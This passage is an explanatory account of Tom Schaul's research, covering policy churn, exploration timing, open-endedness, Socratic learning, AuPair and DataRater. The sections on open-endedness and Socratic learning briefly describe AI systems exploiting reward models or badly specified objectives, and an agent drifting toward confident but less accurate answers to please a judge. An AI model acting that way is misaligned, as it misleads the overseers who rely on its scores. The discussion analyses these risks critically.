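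With eight situations and eight actions, the agent typically learned about three situations first and then the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last. It is less certain that this explains plateaus in full-sized agents. Schaul and his co-authors hypothesized that collecting pellets, avoiding ghosts and eating ghosts might compete in this way in Ms. Pac-Man, but they also noted that some large agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus. Their possible remedies included training separate networks and merging them later, or using a form of prioritized replay to rebalance the data. The name "ray interference" comes from a diagram of the learning paths that looks a little like a ray fish.

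### When to explore

Adding some random actions to an agent's behavior weakens the coupling but doesn't settle when the agent should take them. In the usual method, ε-greedy exploration, the agent chooses anew at every step, taking a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. *When should agents explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari, Ostrovski, Borsa and Schaul, 2021) compared this with longer periods of exploration. It gave the example of learning to ride a bicycle, which takes sustained practice rather than a single turn of the pedal every few minutes.

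Their agents switched between an "exploit" mode, which takes greedy actions, and an "explore" mode, which either acts at random or seeks novelty. In some versions, each exploratory period lasted a fixed 1, 10 or 100 steps. In others, a separate algorithm chose among these lengths based on the scores they produced. Some versions of the agent spent about the same amount of time in each mode.

A "blind" trigger starts exploration after a fixed number of steps or with a fixed probability. An "informed" trigger reacts to how wrong the agent's recent predictions were:

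D = |V(k steps ago) − rewards since then − V(now)|

The rewards and the current value are discounted as usual. If an agent valued its situation at 10, has since collected 3 and now values its situation at 5, then D is 2. A large D suggests that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. Because rewards differ widely between games, the threshold for switching adjusts automatically to keep switches near a chosen rate.

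Pîslar and colleagues tested these options on seven Atari games, five of them known to be hard to explore, with three training runs per game. They used a version of R2D2, a DQN successor with a memory. Switching within an episode gave better overall results than ε-greedy exploration or choosing one mode for a whole episode. The total amount of exploration did not predict the score, so the timing mattered.

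No single setting was best in every game. Small amounts of exploration usually worked well, but the best result on Montezuma's Revenge came from an agent that explored about half the time. Starting an episode in explore mode helped in some games and hurt in others. In a comparison on four games, an informed trigger clearly beat its blind equivalent only on Frostbite. The experiments tested many variants with only three runs of each, so they are stronger evidence that timing matters than that any particular rule is right.

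### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto, John Quan and Ostrovski found that agents also explore in a way their designers had not planned. On 15 Atari games, a single training update changed the agent's greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2. An agent like DQN makes ten million updates, so at a rate of 10%, its greedy action in an average state changes a million times during training.

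"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" (2022) describes how quickly an agent's greedy action, the one it rates highest, changes during learning. Schaul and his colleagues asked more than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. Churn also continued after performance had stopped improving. In Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already optimal, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions.

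A policy can change a great deal with little effect on the score when the actions it switches between have nearly equal values. Suppose an agent values going left at 1.00 and going right at 0.99. An update on an unrelated state raises its estimate for going right by 0.02, to 1.01, and the greedy action switches from left to right. If the original estimates were correct, the switch lowers the expected return by only 0.01.

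Close values are only part of the explanation. A training method that widens the gaps between values did reduce churn substantially. Schaul and colleagues also tested several other possible causes:

- Some games have actions with the same effect, but most switches were between actions that were not equivalent.
- An agent's data change as its policy changes. When the researchers fixed the source of the data partway through training, churn stayed high.
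- Value estimates normally serve as targets for other value estimates, so the targets keep moving. Training on the returns actually received made little difference.
- Replacing the deep network with a linear model made churn drop dramatically.

Schaul and his colleagues concluded that policy churn probably needs both a network in which any update can affect every state and a noisy learning process. Double DQN learns from small batches of experience, which makes its updates noisy.

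The more speculative part of the paper is about exploration. Double DQN normally took a random action 1% of the time, but in many games it still learned well without random actions. The researchers then let an older copy of the network choose the actions, replacing the copy only every 120,000 frames. This removed most of the churn from the agent's behavior and lowered the scores in some games. When they also removed the random actions, performance often collapsed. All the Double DQN agents explored at random during the first 2% of training, so the experiment does not show that churn alone provides enough exploration from the start.

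Unlike ε-greedy exploration, exploration through churn tends to try actions that the agent rates nearly as highly as the best one. This is useful in games where a random move can be fatal, but it may leave the agent stuck when only an action it rates poorly leads anywhere new.

A further experiment showed that agents need much less churn than they have, since replacing the acting copy only about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit. Schaul and his co-authors also speculated that researchers had unknowingly favored designs with useful amounts of churn, but said they had no evidence for this. They hoped for a method that would explore in the same way but that designers could adjust separately from learning.

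### Efforts to reduce churn

Most later work has treated churn as a problem. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski and colleagues warned that it can disrupt methods that correct for data gathered under an older policy. They trained an extra network output to imitate the agent's changing policy. This output smooths out the policy's changes over many updates.

In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) made a broader case against churn, arguing that unintended changes in the value estimates distort the policy and vice versa, and that the errors build up from one update to the next. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of experiences at each update and penalizes changes in the network's outputs on that batch. CHAIN improved Double DQN on a set of simplified Atari-style games, and also improved proximal policy optimization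 (PPO), a popular method that trains a policy directly. With networks four times the usual width, it raised PPO's average final score at controlling a simulated four-legged robot from 3,014 to 4,917.

CHAIN also raised most scores in tests on fixed data sets. Agents gather no new data in these tests, so exploration cannot help them, and the results show only that churn does some harm. The gains in ordinary training more strongly challenge the idea that churn is useful. But CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it, and the experiment with the acting copy had already suggested that a small amount is enough. The two sets of results are compatible if a little churn helps agents and the rest harms them.

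In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) reported some evidence for such a middle level. They added six improvements to Rainbow and measured churn on the game Phoenix, removing one component at a time.

| Version of the agent | Greedy actions changed per update | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.8% | 330,000 |
| Without Munchausen learning, which adds a term for the policy's own preferences to the reward | 11.0% | 184,000 |
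| Without the newer method of predicting the range of returns | 0.5% | 187,000 |
| Without the larger image-processing network | 4.5% | 21,000 |

Clark and colleagues suggested that the complete agent's level of churn did no harm and might help exploration. The first three rows fit this idea, but the last row had a similar level of churn to the complete agent and by far the lowest score, so churn explains little by itself. Each component also affects much besides churn, and the measurements come from a single game.

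Two later papers connect churn with loss of plasticity, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (2025), Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that churn gets worse as plasticity declines and that reducing churn improves learning. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a network that combines a fixed pathway with one that learns.

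Unstable value estimates can prevent exploration. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a small maze task in which PPO changed its policy too early, based on inaccurate value estimates. The new policy then avoided the places where the agent could have gathered data to correct those estimates. The proposed remedy is to keep the policy being evaluated fixed until the estimates settle, while a separate policy collects data.

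In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues addressed the related problem that separate training runs can produce very different policies. Their method makes the agent act more randomly where its value estimates are uncertain. On 18 control tasks, it reduced the differences between policies by about two orders of magnitude, though the agents needed somewhat more experience to learn. Designers can directly adjust how much randomness the method adds, so it is closer to the controllable exploration that Schaul and colleagues wanted than to churn.

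### AI for social good

Schaul also co-organized two workshops called "AI for the Social Good" at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, in 2019 and 2022. He wrote the first workshop's report with Claudia Clopath, Ruben De Winne and Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan. Clopath and De Winne also co-wrote the second report with him.

In 2020 all four co-wrote "AI for Social Good: Unlocking the Opportunity for Positive Impact" with 20 others. The paper, published in *Nature Communications*, set out guidelines for work in this area. Nenad Tomašev was the first author and Schaul the second to last. Schaul's publication list marks both of them and six others with an asterisk, its usual sign for equal contributions. Because the guidelines are joint work, they are evidence of Schaul's public engagement more than of his individual research. His home page includes the paper among six selected papers, alongside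 those on ray interference and policy churn.

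## Open-ended learning, language models and team leadership, 2023–2026

In 2023 Schaul returned to two older subjects. With Robert Lange and others, he used machine learning to design new evolution strategies, the kind of method he had studied in his thesis. With Akhil Bagaria, he studied how an agent can narrow a large set of possible goals down to useful ones. This followed from the 2015 paper on universal value functions, which had left open where goals come from.

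The same year, Schaul and 23 co-authors published a paper on using models of images and text to supply an agent's rewards. His publication list shows it as his first paper with Tim Rocktäschel, a DeepMind researcher who works on open-ended learning. Their second followed in 2024.

### A definition of open-endedness

Foundation models, such as large language models, learn from huge fixed datasets. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues argued that this would not be enough to produce artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argued that ASI would also need open-endedness, a system's capacity to keep producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. The paper presents the group's views, not Schaul's alone. Edward Hughes and Michael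 Dennis were equal first authors, Schaul was seventh of eight, and Rocktäschel was last.

Their definition imagines an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as designs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if artifacts that are harder to predict always lie ahead. For every t and every T > t, there must be a later T′ such that

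E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always helps. Whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

For example, an engineer who has seen 10 aircraft designs might have an expected error of 2 when predicting the 20th and 3 when predicting the 30th. The designs are novel because the expected error is higher for the later design, and they are learnable if the expected error on the 20th falls to 1.5 once the engineer has seen 15 designs.

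A television showing random noise fails the test because the observer soon learns the statistical pattern and then sees nothing new. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays surprising, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Prioritized experience replay did not make this distinction, which is why it was weak when rewards were random.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft designs, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. It also depends on the time span. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept developing new abilities for about a month before the novelty leveled off.

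Hughes and colleagues counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones, though it could only play Go. Foundation models cover a vast range of subjects, but an observer who had fully learned the patterns in their training data would eventually stop being surprised by their output. People may not notice this because they forget much of what they have read.

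The formula is weaker than the everyday idea in that it requires the prediction error to keep rising but sets no minimum increase. A system whose novelty grows by ever smaller amounts would also qualify.

### The argument for open-ended AI

Hughes and his co-authors accepted that a data set could in principle produce ASI, but thought it unlikely that anyone could assemble one efficiently in advance. To surprise an observer, a system has to adapt to what the observer has already seen, and people seldom record in full how ideas and inventions develop. They therefore favored systems that collect their own data as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results. Foundation models would give such systems a sense of what people find interesting, which earlier open-ended programs had lacked. The paper outlined four overlapping approaches: reinforcement learning, self-improvement,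 automatic task generation and evolutionary algorithms.

The paper contains no experiments. Its forecast that progress from scaling up training on passive data would "soon plateau" is hard to check, because developers have since combined such training with reinforcement learning. The central claim is more convincing for ASI that people can use and supervise than for every possible ASI. An ASI whose discoveries no human could follow would be novel but not learnable, so it would not be open-ended for human observers.

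Hughes has continued to promote the idea. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) summarizes a talk in which he predicted that open-endedness would become the central principle of AI development and that systems would define problems as well as solve them.

### What the paper proposed on safety

Hughes and colleagues treated safety as part of the design. They listed several problems and wrote that a powerful open-ended system with those problems was not one "we should be striving to build".

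Open-ended search is an aggressive form of exploration, so a system acting in the real world could do damage while trying things out, or exploit a badly specified objective. Its discoveries could also have harmful uses. People need to understand at least part of what the system produces in order to oversee it. If they can no longer follow it, the system also stops being open-ended for them.

Steering an open-ended system is harder, because it often has no clear objective that a designer could change and is unpredictable by design. Hughes and his co-authors described directing such a system effectively without ending its open-endedness as an open problem. They also warned that systems that are safe on their own could cause trouble together, and that governments would need to adapt rules quickly as new capabilities appeared.

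Since nobody can foresee every failure, the authors wanted safety measures that get stronger by adapting to new failures. This works only if the early failures are small enough to recover from, and the paper gives no reason to expect that. Most of its other suggestions, such as better tools for interpreting what a system has learned, come from existing safety research, and the authors didn't test them on an open-ended system.

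### Socratic learning

The best evidence of Schaul's own views is *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), an essay he wrote alone and presented as an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024. In it, he asked how far an AI system could improve without new information from outside.

Schaul used the term "Socratic learning" for recursive self-improvement through language inside a closed system. An agent in the system reads and writes language, and some of what it writes becomes its later input. An outside observer measures the agent's progress but cannot send the results back in, so the agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function. Schaul compared this to a circle of philosophers, starting with Socrates and his disciples, who go on talking undisturbed for millennia.

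He gave three conditions for success:

- **Feedback** must contain enough information to learn from, and it must stay aligned with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage** must stay broad. The agent produces its own data, which could become narrower over time. Accurate scores don't solve this, because an agent may never try the behavior that would score best.
- **Capacity** means enough memory and computing power. Schaul set this condition aside, expecting that growth in computing would make any shortage temporary.

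The essay's abstract presents these conditions as sufficient for mastering "any desired capability", but the body introduces them as necessary, a weaker claim. The argument that they are also sufficient is based on past successes of large-scale reinforcement learning, such as AlphaGo, rather than a proof.

His example was a closed system for mathematics, with a program that checks proofs, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of lemmas, or intermediate results. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. It also writes lemmas and learns to make them more reusable, and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem connected with prime numbers. Schaul acknowledged that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem because a computer can check the proofs.

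### Language games

Schaul thought that no existing training method provided good enough feedback for language in general. Predicting the next word gives an objective score, but the score doesn't closely match what people want from a model. Human ratings reflect what people want, but they come from outside the system. Developers can train a reward model to imitate the ratings and build it into the system, but the agent may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

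He proposed language games instead, by which he meant rule-governed exchanges in language that end with a score for the players. Debates and negotiations can take this form. Playing the games generates new data, and the scores provide feedback. The term comes from Wittgenstein, whom Schaul had already cited in his 2011 paper on measuring intelligence.

The essay recommends many narrow games over one universal game, because a reliable score is easier to design for a narrow task. A "meta-game" determines which games the agent plays. In more ambitious versions, the agent chooses when to switch games or writes new ones as code. Schaul linked the choice of when to switch to his 2021 work on the timing of exploration. Ultimately the agent might modify its own workings, a subject he had written about with Schmidhuber in 2010.

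Schaul writes that language games follow "almost tautologically" from the need for data and feedback. His definition covers every interactive way of generating language data with a usable score, so it rules out very little, and the difficult part is finding good games. The essay has no experiments and leaves the detailed research plan to future work, although its acknowledgments mention a "1001 Language Games" project team.

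### Gradual misalignment and other objections

A closed system cannot correct its feedback. Suppose the judge in a debate game scores confident answers slightly higher. Training makes the agent more confident and its scores rise, even if its answers become less accurate. The observer can see the problem but cannot intervene. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the underlying weakness when discussing an AI controller for a fusion reactor. A reinforcement learning agent maximizes the reward it is given and does not account for limits that nobody specified.

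Schaul named time and gradual misalignment as the only limits on Socratic learning. He argued that using many games makes alignment less demanding, because no single game has to be perfect. A "meta-critic" only has to identify which games do more good than harm, and it can do so after the agent has played them for a while. He also thought it might be much easier to detect bad behavior afterwards than to design games that prevent it.

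This reply reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the meta-critic has to stay aligned too, and by the time it rejects a game, the agent has already learned from it. Schaul wrote that the meta-game has no well-defined feedback once the agent invents and selects its own games. He left open whether a measure such as learning progress could provide that feedback.

His practical advice was more cautious than the thought experiment. He wrote that when people build ASI, they will "almost surely" want to keep checking the process and probably intervene during training. Readable descriptions of the games, with a learning curve for each, would give them something to adjust. This is sensible, but a system that people monitor and correct is no longer closed, so the essay's strongest safeguard falls outside its main argument.

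Another objection is that conversation alone cannot establish facts that depend on observation. The philosophers could work out the consequences of what they already knew, but not whether a new drug is safe. Schaul cited the philosopher David Chalmers in support of the view that language may be enough for thinking and understanding, without any senses, but even if it is, the philosophers would still need a trial to learn whether the drug is safe. Earlier in 2024, Schaul and his co-authors on the open-endedness paper had written that ASI would need to interact with "a source of evidence". A closed system can include a proof checker, but it cannot make new observations of the outside world. Schaul acknowledged that he had chosen to analyze the clearest case, not the most practical one.

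An agent trained on its own writing may also produce less and less varied language. Schaul expected the strategies of competing players and a wide range of games to supply some of the missing variety, but he conceded that preventing such narrowing might be "highly non-trivial".

### AuPair

Schaul's 2025 papers on language models are much more practical. Two of them are about choosing which examples a model should learn from, a problem he had worked on since prioritized experience replay.

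*AuPair* (Mavalankar, Mansoor and colleagues, 2025) presented a method for repairing faulty computer programs with a language model. A common approach is to ask the model for many corrected versions and keep the one that passes the most tests. AuPair adds a different worked example to each request, showing a faulty program and a better version of it.

The method first has the model attempt many repairs and saves every pair in which the new program scores higher than the old one. It then tries each pair as an example on a separate set of problems and records the resulting scores. The pair with the best average comes first. The algorithm subtracts that pair's scores from everyone else's, sets negative results to zero and picks the best of what remains. A small invented case shows the effect:

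| Example pair | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Average | Average after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

B has the second-best average but adds nothing to A, so the algorithm picks C next.

Mavalankar and colleagues tested AuPair with five language models on seven collections of competitive programming problems. With Gemini 1.5 Pro and 144 attempts per problem, the best repairs passed 51.3% of the tests on average. Repeated attempts without the chosen examples reached 16.1%, and a method in which the model first criticizes its own program reached 15.8%. Twelve chosen example pairs did as well as 32 random ones.

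These figures probably overstate how much the model learned about debugging. Many of Gemini 1.5 Pro's original programs failed because they ignored the required format, which the examples would have shown it. On the easiest problems, with up to 32 attempts, AuPair raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 42 percentage points, compared with 20 for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. The method also needs a reliable way to score answers, which programming tests provide but many other tasks lack.

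Aditi Mavalankar, who had also co-written the open-endedness paper, came up with the concept and ran experiments. According to the paper, she and Schaul designed the algorithm and led the project.

### DataRater

While AuPair chooses examples to show a trained model, *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) is about choosing the data to train it on. Developers usually filter text with hand-written rules. DataRater is a second, smaller network that learns how useful each piece of text is. Schaul was the ninth of 12 authors, four of whom shared first authorship.

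The rater gives each text x in a batch a score φ(x), and a formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w(x) = e^φ(x) / Σ e^φ(x′)

The sum runs over all the texts in the batch. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model then takes a few training steps in which texts with higher weights have more influence, and the researchers measure its error on text held back from training. Every step is differentiable, so they can calculate how a small change in the rater's parameters would have altered that error. They adjust the rater to reduce the error and repeat the process. DataRater therefore learns its measure of usefulness, while prioritized replay used one that its designers had picked, the temporal-difference error.

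Calian and colleagues then used the trained rater to discard the lowest-scoring text. The best share to remove was 10% for C4 (a carefully filtered collection of web pages), 50% for a less filtered version, and 75% for the Pile (the least filtered of the three). In the best case, a model with a billion parameters matched the usual performance with 46.6% less computation, including the computation used for filtering. Across three data sets, four model sizes and seven measures, filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons.

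The saving excludes the computation used to train the rater, which is about 58% of that needed to train a single billion-parameter model. Even at the highest saving, the rater reduces total computation only from the second such model onward. On C4 the gains were small, and some test results got worse. The rater also learned to give higher ratings to text that resembles the rest of the collection. On the Pile, which is more than 97% English, its low-rated samples included text in other languages as well as garbled characters. A developer who wanted a multilingual model would have to train the rater on a different target.

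### Other work in 2025

Schaul's publication list for 2025 also includes two papers led by David Abel, one on what counts as an agent and the other on plasticity. Each has 16 authors, listed mostly in alphabetical order. The technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google's family of AI models, is also on the list, but Schaul shares the credit with more than 3,000 contributors, so the credit shows little about his own part.

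### Leading the reinforcement learning team

Schaul advertised a job on DeepMind's reinforcement learning team in May and June 2025. He called it "a small team led by David Silver" in a post that appears to belong with those advertisements. News of Silver's departure from DeepMind came in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, had hired other DeepMind veterans, including Wojciech Czarnecki, whom Schaul had thanked in the Socratic learning essay.

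Schaul was leading the team by June 2026. A Google DeepMind job advertisement online that month, *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning*, describes the team as "led by Tom Schaul", as does Google's *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning, DeepMind* (2026), posted on July 2. He therefore took over during the preceding year, probably when Silver left.

Both advertisements credit team members with important roles in DQN, AlphaGo, AlphaStar, Gemini and other systems over the past decade. The team's membership changed over that period, and most of these achievements predate Schaul's leadership. The preferred experience is a better guide to the team's current work, and includes reinforcement learning for language models and other sequence models, learning from preferences, and AI agents.

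Rocktäschel has also left DeepMind, and the company reorganized in August 2026. Late that month, Schaul's home page still listed him as a senior staff research scientist. Someone with that title could lead a team, but the page may be out of date, since its selection of papers ends in 2022.
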